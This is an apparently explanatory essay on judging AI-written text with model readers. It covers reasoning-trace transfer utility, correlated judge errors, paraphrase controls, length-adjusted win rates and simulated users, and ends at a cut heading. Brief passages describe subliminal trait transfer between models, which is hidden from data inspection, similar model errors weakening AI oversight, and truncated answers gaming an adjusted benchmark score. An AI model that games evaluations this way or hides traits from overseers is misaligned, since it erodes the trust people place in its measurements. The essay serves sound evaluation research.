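The invented curves below use five points instead of 50 and give the percentage of correct answers.

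| Share of trace shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 25 | 35 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 54 |
| Writer B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 90 | 40 |

The two writers would score the same if readers were tested only on complete traces. The curves show that A's early steps help the reader, while B's reader makes almost no progress until the end. But a trace that gave the answer in its first sentence could score 90. The researchers therefore also measure how evenly readers' first successes are spread along the trace. This second score is low when most readers first succeed at the same point.

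Transfer utility does not measure how much a trace improves the weak model's accuracy, because the researchers don't account for the model's accuracy without a trace. This omission is not a problem when all writers are compared on the same problems.

### Do accurate models write less useful traces?

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces by giving 12 open-weight models 5,000 competition math problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic questions from law-school admission tests. The main readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion.

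The most accurate writer, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81 percent of the problems but came 11th in transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B solved only 58 percent and came second. Across writers and problem sets, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 shared the third-highest accuracy, at 70 percent, and came first and third in transfer utility, so the abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong.

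The correlation is also weaker than it looks because it pools 36 results, from 12 writers on three problem sets that differ in difficulty. The table separates the sets, using the published scores.

| Problems | Average writer accuracy (%) | Average transfer utility (%) | Rank correlation across writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 83 | 45 | −0.25 |
| Law-school logic | 57 | 48 | −0.06 |
| Graduate science | 50 | 55 | −0.13 |

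The writers were most accurate on math, where the weak readers did worst. Pooling the sets therefore produces a stronger negative correlation than any one set shows. With 12 writers, a rank correlation must be about 0.59 in size to be statistically significant, and all of these are well below that. The published interval of −0.42 to −0.36 is narrow because the researchers resampled traces but kept the same 12 writers, so it doesn't show how the correlation would change with other writers.

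The choice of traces may add a further bias. Roytburg and colleagues write in one place that they used only problems that every writer solved, but in an appendix that they used all the problems each writer solved. Their leakage analysis covers about 63,500 correct traces, which fits the second description. In that case, a weak writer's traces would come mostly from easy problems.

Suppose the reader gets 60 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones right, whatever trace it sees. A strong writer solves 50 easy and 40 hard problems, so its transfer utility is 42 percent. A weak writer solves the same 50 easy problems but only 10 hard ones, and it scores 53 percent although its traces are no more useful. All 12 models solved the same 1,761 problems, and comparing the writers only on those would remove this bias.

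Some differences are too large to explain this way. On math, GPT-OSS-120B solved 96 percent of the problems and Kimi-K2 solved 93 percent, so they must have solved mostly the same ones. But GPT-OSS-120B's transfer utility was 35 percent, while Kimi-K2's was 60 percent. Models with about the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their traces help a weak model.

### Length and answer leakage

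Kimi-K2's math traces averaged 2,164 tokens and GPT-OSS-120B's averaged 581, so length could explain the gap. Across the experiment, transfer utility and length had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers used a regression to remove the part of each writer's score that length predicts, then compared the new ranking with the old one. The two rankings agreed at 0.73 when all the results were pooled, but only at 0.41 on math and 0.44 on science, where much of the original ranking depended on length.

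A regression on 12 writers can't show what would happen if a long trace were shortened. Testing that would require a re-styling control. A model could cut Kimi-K2's traces to about 581 tokens while keeping the steps in order, and the same readers could then be given the shortened traces.

Transfer utility also doesn't account for reading time. OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens, while Gemma-3-12B's, the shortest, averaged 686. At 0.75 words per token and 240 words per minute, a person would need about 18 minutes to read an average trace from OpenReasoning-32B and 2 minutes for one from Gemma-3-12B, and probably longer for math.

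To check for leakage, Roytburg and colleagues found where each trace first stated the correct answer and recalculated the scores using only the text before that point. The new ranking agreed with the old one at 0.84 on average, but at only 0.61 on science. Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on math and from second to ninth on science, and OpenReasoning-32B then ranked first on all three problem sets.

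Some leaks probably remain, since the detector found only 74 percent of the sentences that stated the answer in a hand-labeled sample from math. Even so, Kimi-K2 still led GPT-OSS-120B by 13 points on math (43 to 30 percent), so leakage explains only part of the original 25-point gap.

### No people read the traces

The two main readers ranked the writers very similarly, with an average agreement of 0.90 (0.80 on math, 0.96 on science and 0.93 on logic). A third reader, OLMo-3-7B, agreed with them at between 0.80 and 0.96. The researchers also tried stronger readers on some of the problems, including one with 70 billion parameters. These agreed with Phi-3-Mini at between 0.74 and 0.93, so the ranking does not depend on one small model.

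Roytburg and colleagues did not test the traces on human readers, and they acknowledge that traces may suit people differently. People served only as annotators, for example counting how often a trace changed direction.

The test would be simple to run with people. Each person would get a problem and the first quarter, half or three quarters of a trace, then try to finish the solution. They could see only one opening per problem, since they would remember it when they saw another. Comparing the human curve with the model curve could show that people fall behind at a particular point, such as where a trace switches methods.

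Without such a test, the agreement among the readers may only reflect habits that models share and people don't.

### Why many readers may count as few

Suppose eight models read the same notes and all do well. Eight independent successes would be strong evidence, but models tend to fail and succeed on the same questions. Their error correlation, r, is 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 if the two always fail together. If every pair of n readers has the same correlation, the average of their scores is only as precise as the average of this many independent readers:

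effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each reader's score has variance v, the average of n correlated scores has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. The average of m independent scores has variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number. The same arithmetic is used to adjust for several answers from one person in Google's comprehension trial.

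| Readers | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

When readers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, eight readers are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. Adding one reader with different errors helps more than adding a dozen similar ones.

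Model judges' errors are correlated enough that a panel is worth far fewer independent judges than it contains. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent ones. Models from different families, with different prompt styles or training seeds, still shared errors.

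Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. When models failed a multiple-choice question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same tendency in much larger collections of models, one of which has 349. When two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share characteristics or are more accurate. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines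 AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that training models to follow instructions worsens the trend toward more similar mistakes. A panel of the best current models may therefore provide less independent evidence than an equally large panel of older ones.

These figures come from judges and test-takers, and a panel that reads study notes may behave differently. Some questions are hard for every reader, which raises the error correlation regardless of the notes. A developer can remove much of this effect by also giving each reader the comparison text and correlating the readers' gains instead of their errors. The effective number calculated from the gains would describe the evidence about the notes.

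Even a high effective number describes only models. Models from six companies could use the compressed notation that students mostly could not.

### Choosing readers for a panel

A panel is most informative when its readers differ in known ways. If a small model from one company fails with a text and a large model from another succeeds, the cause could be size, training data or network architecture. Comparing models that differ in only one of these respects can separate the causes.

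| Possible cause | Readers to compare |
|---|---|
| Size | Small and large models from one family, trained on the same data |
| Training lineage | Models of similar size and design with different base models, data and teachers |
| Architecture | Models of similar size and different design, trained on the same data |

Reader and writer rarely match exactly, but Roytburg and colleagues found a sign that shared lineage also helps when they used Qwen2.5-14B as a reader. On math, its transfer utility was 33 points higher than Phi-3-Mini's with traces from the four writers built on Qwen models, and 24 points higher with traces from the other eight. The Qwen-based writers also rose in the ranking, by an average of two places on math, one on science and half a place on logic.

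One of the four was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so choosing one model per company doesn't rule out close relatives. Qwen2.5-14B is also larger than Phi-3-Mini, so size may have contributed to the difference. Testing a reader of the same size from an unrelated family would show whether it did.

Inspecting a model's training data may not reveal the traits it inherited from another model. Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2025, called subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with, say, cats and have it continue lists of numbers, then train a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, although the lists never mention cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes successful experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen and Gemma models.

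That paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of weights added to the model, so other kinds of training may not produce it. The experiments also concern models that train on text, while a panel's readers only read it. Still, they show that a teacher's output can carry a trait that a person looking through it would miss. Two readers that learned from the same teacher may share preferences that no one can trace in the data, so a developer should count them as related.

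The developer should also keep at least two held-out readers, from lineages that the panel doesn't include, and show them only the final text. If the developer revises the notes because these readers did badly, the readers have become part of development, and the next version needs new held-out readers.

### Reporting every reader

An average score across several readers may not describe any one of them. Roytburg and colleagues asked three weak models to find errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted into correct math traces, and tested whether traces from writers with higher transfer utility were easier to check. They scored the checking with F1, which is high when a model catches most of the faulty traces and raises few false alarms.

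| Checker | Balanced accuracy (%; guessing gives 50) | Correlation between transfer utility and F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 87 | 0.85 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | −0.61 |

The average correlation of 0.36 is misleading because the benefit was large for two checkers and reversed for the third, Llama-3.2-1B. That model did worse than guessing, so it probably couldn't do the task at all, and its result is weak evidence about the traces. A report should give each reader's basic ability at the task alongside its result, so that others can tell whether a low score reflects the text or the reader.

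The lowest score on a panel can also be low by chance. If eight readers benefit equally from a text and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest will fall about 4 points below the average. Testing the lowest-scoring reader again on new questions shows whether it really has trouble with the text.

A full table can also change how a headline result looks. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning about one question helps predict its answer to another. GPT-5-mini made the predictions for 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, once from the model's answer to the first question alone and once from that answer plus its reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points the reasoning added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

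| Reasoning written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Hong and Roth point out that Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini had to predict Llama, and an average of 18.2 when it had to predict the other two models. Mistral's reasoning showed the opposite pattern, adding 18.4 points for Mistral and an average of 20.4 for the others. Both comparisons are misleading because they change which model GPT-5-mini has to predict, and reasoning from any source helped least when that model was Mistral.

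Within each column, where the predicted model is the same, that model's own reasoning helps most, but only by 1.3 to 3.1 points over the average for the other two models' reasoning. The standard error of the 24.0 figure is about 1.5 points, so these advantages are uncertain. Most of what the reasoning contributes helps predict any of the three models, probably because it repeats facts from the passage. The published prompts do not show GPT-5-mini the passage, so those facts could help it work out the right answer to the second question directly.

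Changing the reader made a bigger difference than changing the writer. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama, the gain from Llama's reasoning fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points. A simpler explanation, which quotes the sentence that most influenced Llama's answer, added 16.9 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.9 for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning helped both readers most, but a developer deciding whether to show the quoted sentence would get very different results from each. Hong and Roth did not test people and leave open how closely either reader's results match human understanding.

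### Larger models and human reading times

Research on reading times suggests that better language models can be worse stand-ins for human readers. This research uses surprisal, which measures how unlikely a word is according to a model. If the model gives the next word a probability p, the word's surprisal is −log₂ p, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. People read predictable words faster, so a model that assigns high surprisal to the words people find unexpected should predict where they slow down.

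For years, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting human reading times. From about 2022, studies with larger models found the reverse, as reflected in the title of *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022). In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh (2023) varied model size and training data separately. Most models of modern size fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and the fit worsened after that. Oh concludes that large models fit worse mainly because of the amount of data they are trained on.

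Oh and Linzen (*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, 2025) find the same rise and fall in two collections of reading times, one from people who revealed a text word by word and one from eye tracking. They blame two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory of the training data. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. The model can therefore predict the name of Elvis Presley's birthplace in a text, but many people are surprised by the name when they read it.

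The second is short-term memory of the text. When a passage repeats earlier sentences, models predict the repeated words almost perfectly, but people speed up much less than they would if they remembered every word. People also slow down sharply at the main verb of a sentence such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and models underestimate this slowdown. Oh and Linzen recommend training models on about as much text as a person encounters and giving them memories that fade. In some experiments, models that could use only the last few words matched human reading times better.

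Large models may fit human reading times poorly partly because of where in the model researchers measure surprisal. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers usually take its predictions from the last one. In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) found that earlier layers generally predicted reading times better for people reading English as a second language. The layers that predicted best also tended to differ between people with large and small English vocabularies, at least for the first look at a word, so a model that matches one group may match another less well.

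These studies measured reading time, not comprehension, and none tested whether a less capable model better predicts which text people will understand. They do show a problem with the usual assumption that a less capable model is a weak reader. Phi-3-Mini is poor at competition math, but its memory for a trace of several thousand tokens is far better than a person's.

A developer could add a reader that sees only the most recent few hundred words and its own short notes on the earlier text. If a trace helps the ordinary weak reader much more than this restricted reader, it probably relies on details that people would have to turn back to find. Only a test with people can show whether the restricted reader comes closer to human results, for example by comparing both readers' curves with the human curve on the same traces.

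## AI-written prose compared with its own paraphrases

A panel of readers can show whether a text helps more than one model, but not whether the help comes from its content or its exact wording. Researchers can separate the two by rewording the text without changing its content, then testing it again. Two studies from October 2026 compared AI prose with reworded versions on a large scale, but neither tested them on people.

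Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They added five small open models for comparison. They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading.

### Round-trip translation

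Clark and colleagues made paraphrases by round-trip translation. A translation model called NLLB-200 translated each sentence into Japanese and then back into English. Translation models tend to use common wording, so an invented sentence such as "The outage ate the release review budget" might come back as "The outage used up the time set aside for reviewing the release." If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the original model probably used it in place of another way of saying the same thing.

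The table gives examples of the features from the paper and the usual change in text from the nine recent models.

| Feature | Example | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "reader-patience budget" | Fewer |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | Fewer |
| Inanimate subjects of verbs that normally need a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Fewer |
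| Relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" | Fewer, while clauses with "that" became more common |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Fewer in chat and coding, little change in essays |
| Long dependencies | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | Shorter in chat and coding, but not in essays |

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. In the last example, eight words separate "guitar" from "teaches", and the reader has to remember "guitar" until they reach the verb.

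A translator that favors common wording would make almost any text plainer, so part of the change must come from the translator. But the same procedure changed text from the small Llama models much less. In the Olmo family, the change was small for the model trained only to predict text, larger for the version trained to follow instructions, and largest for the version trained to reason. Putting human writing through the same round trip would be a more direct check, but Clark and colleagues report no such test.

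All nine recent models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than people did, but this comparison covers only the essays. The human essays were highly rated work by American students in grades 6 to 12, and skilled adult writers might also use rarer phrases than those students. Most of the models also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that" than people did. The human baseline for conversation was film and television subtitles, which may be simpler than what people write when they explain something.

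### Difficulty inferred, not measured

Clark and colleagues inferred the text's difficulty from earlier experiments, in which people were slower or made more errors when sentences had these features. They did not measure how difficult people found the text itself. The inference is reasonable, but it may not hold for every reader. Programmers often say that a function "swallows" an error, so they may find a sentence with that verb easy even though the verb counts as a difficult feature.

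Comparing two Claude models would be a good way to test the inference. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on these features in 19 of 21 comparisons. If the features make AI prose hard to understand, people should understand Opus 5.5's explanations better than Opus 5's when the content is the same.

Clark and colleagues report no human check that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. They rely on earlier research for the claim that round-trip translation preserves it. Japanese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and NLLB-200 translated each sentence separately, so it may have supplied the wrong subject when translating back. Such errors matter little when counting stacked nouns, but they would matter a lot in a comprehension test.

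### Training under a length penalty

Clark and colleagues suspect that models develop this style because developers train them to solve problems in limited space and don't reward clarity. They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that they trained to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. The reward was:

reward = 1 if the sentence is correct (otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

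λ is the penalty per token. The model could write "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote", and both counted as correct. With λ at 0.1, the shorter version earned 0.1 more. Some runs also had a second penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the original model's behavior.

If two correct sentences differ by Δ tokens, this training, at its theoretical optimum, multiplies the odds of the shorter one by e^(λΔ/β). Suppose the original model uses each version half the time, Δ is 1, and β is 0.04, the value the researchers used. A λ of 0.01 raises the share of the shorter version to 56 percent, and a λ of 0.1 raises it to 92 percent. Without the second penalty, the formula sets no limit on how far training can shift the odds toward the shorter version.

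The results fit this pattern. Without the second penalty, every length penalty the researchers tried made the model drop "that" in over 98 percent of cases, whereas people keep or drop it depending on context. With the second penalty, the shift was more gradual. The model also began to drop "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, such as "sure that". Of the four unrelated constructions tested, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the second penalty.

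This experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for compressed language, which is relevant to systems that reward short summaries based on a reader model's accuracy. But the change was leaving out "that", which is ordinary in English, and the experiment did not produce stacked nouns or strange verbs. It also can't show that length penalties caused the style of the nine large models, because the researchers couldn't observe how those models were trained.

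### Predicted reading times for 496 articles

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 human-written news articles with the same facts. It refused four, which left 496 pairs.

They then used RoBERTa-RT, a model they had trained on eye-tracking recordings of people reading other texts, to estimate how long people would take to read each version. No one read the articles for this study.

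| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Predicted total reading time (seconds) | 117.1 | 115.6 |
| Predicted time per word (milliseconds) | 229.9 | 233.4 |

The model predicts that people would finish the rewrite 1.5 seconds sooner but spend 3.5 milliseconds longer on each word. These differences are statistically significant, so the model's predictions differ consistently between the two versions, but people's actual reading times may not.

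On texts it had not been trained on, RoBERTa-RT's predictions differed from measured reading times by an average of 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the predicted difference between the AI prose and its paraphrases. Averaging over 496 pairs cancels most of the random error, but not a consistent error. The model was trained on newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedic texts. If it overestimates reading times for AI prose by just 3.5 milliseconds per word, that error would account for the whole difference.

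Even if the increase in time per word were accurate, it would not show that any word had become harder to read. Suppose a text has 40 short words that take 150 milliseconds each and 60 long words that take 280, for an average of 228. If an editor removes five of the short words, the average rises to 232, although every remaining word takes as long as before. The rewrites did have fewer words, and the words were longer on average. Cekini and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between brevity and effort per word, but some of the increase may come only from the higher proportion of long words.

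The two studies measured the predictability of AI prose differently, which may explain why their results also seem to disagree. Clark and colleagues looked at sequences of two or three words and found more unusual ones in AI prose than in its paraphrases. Cekini and colleagues used a language model that takes in much more of the preceding text, and found that words in the rewrites were more predictable than in the human originals. A phrase can be rare in general but easy to predict from the paragraph before it, at least for a language model. Cekini and colleagues say that tests with people are still needed to establish effects on effort and comprehension.

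### How to run a paraphrase control

The same methods can show whether a model's gain from an optimized text depends on the text's wording. A developer could test the study notes on the court ruling as follows.

1. Have a model from another training lineage reword both the optimized notes and the plain summary they will be compared with. A close relative of the original writer may reuse its phrasing.
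2. List the facts that each test question depends on, and have a person who hasn't seen the scores check that both versions of each text contain them.
3. Give all the versions about the same length and the same headings, lists and bold type.
4. Count the suspected features, such as stacked nouns, to confirm that the rewording removed them.
5. Test the original and reworded notes on held-out models and on randomly assigned people, using the same questions.

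Suppose the results are as follows. The figures are invented and give the gain over the plain summary in percentage points.

| Reader | Original notes | Reworded notes | Lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| People | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the facts are the same, 9 points of the model's 12-point gain depend on the wording of the original notes. The other 3 probably come from the content, such as which facts the notes include. Students gain 4 points with either wording, so the content seems to help them and the optimized wording seems to add nothing. A developer who kept choosing notes by the model's score would mostly be choosing wording that makes no difference to students.

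With 200 people per version and a standard deviation of 18 points, the 95 percent interval for the human loss runs from about −3.5 to 3.5 points. This rules out a loss as large as the model's 9 points, but a loss of 3 points is still possible.

The reworded plain summary shows how much rewording alone lowers the score. If the model scores 2 points lower with it than with the original plain summary, rewording probably lowers the score by about 2 points for any text. Only 7 of the 9 points lost by rewording the optimized summary would then be due to something special about its wording.

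### When a paraphrase misleads

A paraphrase may lose content, and even a small loss can be mistaken for an effect of wording. If the reworded notes omit two facts and the model therefore gets two questions wrong on a 20-question quiz, its score falls by 10 percentage points, more than the whole loss in the example. The developer should also calculate the gains using only the questions whose facts remain in the paraphrase.

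A paraphrase may also be clearer than the original. Suppose rewording removes a fact that raised people's scores by 2 points but also fixes awkward sentences, which raises them by 2 points. People gain 4 points from each version, as in the table, although both content and wording affected their scores. Scores on individual questions can reveal this, because they will fall on questions about the missing fact and rise on others. A second paraphrase made by a different method also helps, since it is unlikely to have the same faults.

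Rewording sometimes keeps the pattern the developer wants to test. In the essays Clark and colleagues studied, round-trip translation significantly changed the number of stacked nouns for only two models and did not shorten dependencies. If a model did equally well with the original and translated essays, we would therefore learn almost nothing about whether those features matter.

Even if the model still gains from a good paraphrase, the text may not help people. The paraphrase can keep a leaked answer or an unexplained legal doctrine, so the model could gain 12 points from both versions while people learn nothing they can use.

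Human readers may benefit from the wording itself. Suppose students gain 8 points from the original notes and 1 point from a paraphrase with the same facts. The original may help more because it defines each term before using it or keeps a condition next to the rule it limits. A developer who treated every gain that depends on wording as a flaw would reject the better notes.

### Adjusting for length and style

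A re-styling control keeps the content but changes the length or format. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (a simple code for headings, bold type and lists). On 30 of the pairs, four judges preferred markdown 73 to 97 percent of the time, and the fifth preferred it 53 percent of the time. Two people preferred it 57 percent of the time on average.

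Soumik concludes that the judges are biased and that markdown has no real readability advantage. The gap between most of the judges and the people is large, but 60 human preferences are too few to distinguish a mild preference for markdown from no preference. The people also gave only their preferences, so markdown might still help them find or remember information.

If researchers can't rewrite every answer, they can adjust the scores statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

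log-odds of winning = model + length difference + difficulty of the instruction

They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the chance of winning. In an invented example, there is no difficulty term, the model term is 0.2 and the length term is 0.48. These add up to log-odds of 0.68, or a 66 percent chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 55 percent.

To test the adjustment, they told the baseline model itself to be concise or detailed, and compared the results with its standard answers.

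| Instruction to the model | Raw win rate (%) | Adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9 | 41.9 |
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3 | 51.6 |

The adjustment cut the range from 41 points to 10. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models this increase could be due to chance. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because some left out useful information.

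Developers can still exploit the adjusted score. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, the adjustment raised its win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent, because the formula treated the losses as an effect of length. A safeguard reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2 percent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length still moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23 and 29 percent. The formula needs both long and short answers from every model to estimate the effect of length, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model's answers include both.

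AlpacaEval is out of date. Its last official results are from December 2024 and include no frontier models from 2026, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary entry. But similar adjustments are now standard in rankings based on human votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena.ai's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. The French government's Compar:IA also does this.

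Studies disagree on whether model judges still prefer longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of 21 judges. Soumik found a strong preference for longer answers in some of the same models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, while Soumik used pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Developers should therefore test their own judge on padded text before deciding whether to adjust for length.

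Adjusted rankings may not be more accurate than raw ones. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA. Adjusting for format, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. The correlation with Epoch AI's index of model capabilities was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for format alone and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from the votes whether the adjustment removes a bias or a real sign of quality, because better models may also organize their answers better. To find out, researchers would have to vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

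## Simulated users compared with real users

Some developers instruct a model to play a particular reader, such as a pupil, a patient or a customer, and use its behavior in place of a study with people. They do this because adjusting a model judge's score for length or style doesn't make the judge resemble any particular reader. Researchers have begun to check these simulated users by giving real people the same tasks.

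*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on τ-Bench, a benchmark for AI customer service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. In one task, a customer has just bought a 500 ml water bottle and wants the 1,000 ml bottle from another order instead. The customer explains this in a chat, and the agent has to look up the orders, follow the shop's rules and make the change. A program counts the task as a success if the shop's database ends up in the expected state and the agent has given all the required information.

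The researchers used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. People then played the customer in these 18 tasks. Each person did two harder tasks (zero to two successes) and two easier ones (three to five).

The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. The participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all between 18 and 34. Each age group within a dialect or country had about 40 people, except that the researchers found only 22 AAVE speakers over 55. There were about 340 participants in total.

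### Errors in opposite directions

Seshadri and colleagues summarize the mismatch as a calibration error:

calibration error = w₁ × |h₁ − s₁| + … + w₆ × |h₆ − s₆|

For each of the six groups of tasks, h is the agent's success rate with people, s is its success rate with simulated users, and w is the group's share of the human conversations. The bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. For US participants, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The table shows the two groups of tasks with the largest errors.

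| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated users (%) | US participants (%) | Difference | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.8 | +30.8 | 30.8 |
| Three | 60 | 39.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Average | 30 | 34.9 | +4.9 | 25.9 |

The simulation predicted worse results than real users got on the hardest tasks and better results than they got on the moderate ones. The average absolute gap is 25.9 points, but the average signed gap is only 4.9 points because the two errors nearly cancel.

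The same thing happens across all 18 tasks. The agent succeeded 50.0 percent of the time with simulated users and 45.2 percent with US participants. With speakers of Standard American English it succeeded 50.6 percent of the time, almost the same as with simulated users, but the calibration error for these speakers was still 11.7 points.

If all six groups of tasks had about the same weight, the simulation was off by about 10 points on average in the other four, and nearly all of that error came from people doing worse than the simulation. The hardest tasks were the exception.

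### How much of the error is chance

Part of the 30.8-point gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. They used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates, so chance results count as errors of the simulation. If the agent has a 20 percent chance of completing a task with a simulated user, it has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs. The agent would therefore complete some of the tasks that scored 0 out of 5 if they were run again. Likewise, it would fail some of the tasks that scored 5 out of 5.

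This can't easily explain the gap on the moderate tasks. GPT-4o averaged 68 percent over all 115 retail tasks, so a group that scored 60 percent should stay about there or rise a little when rerun. But the 60 percent comes from only 15 conversations, so its standard error is about 13 points. Running each task fifty more times with simulated users would cost little and settle both questions.

Chance variation in the human results also raises the calibration error, because the formula counts every random difference as positive. Even a simulator that gave exactly the right success rate for every group of tasks would have a calibration error of about 5 points when compared with a sample of 40 people, and about 2 points when compared with the whole US sample. It is therefore fair to compare errors between groups of similar size, but not between one small group and the whole US sample.

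| Age of US participants | Success, Standard American English (%) | Success, AAVE (%) | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The agent served AAVE speakers worse than speakers of Standard American English at every age, and the simulation also predicted their results less accurately. The difference in success between the two dialects was still significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because all the AAVE speakers they kept were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white. The agent succeeded 46.2 percent of the time with participants from India, 43.5 percent with those from Kenya and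 43.7 percent with those from Nigeria. The calibration errors were 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. The differences in success between countries were not significant.

One simulated customer can't match all of these groups at once. Seshadri and colleagues gave the model a typical first name and a city from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. They also asked the model to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group. Some of those tasks would have moved anyway, so they would need to rerun the original prompt to see how many moved because of the new instruction.

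### People as the yardstick

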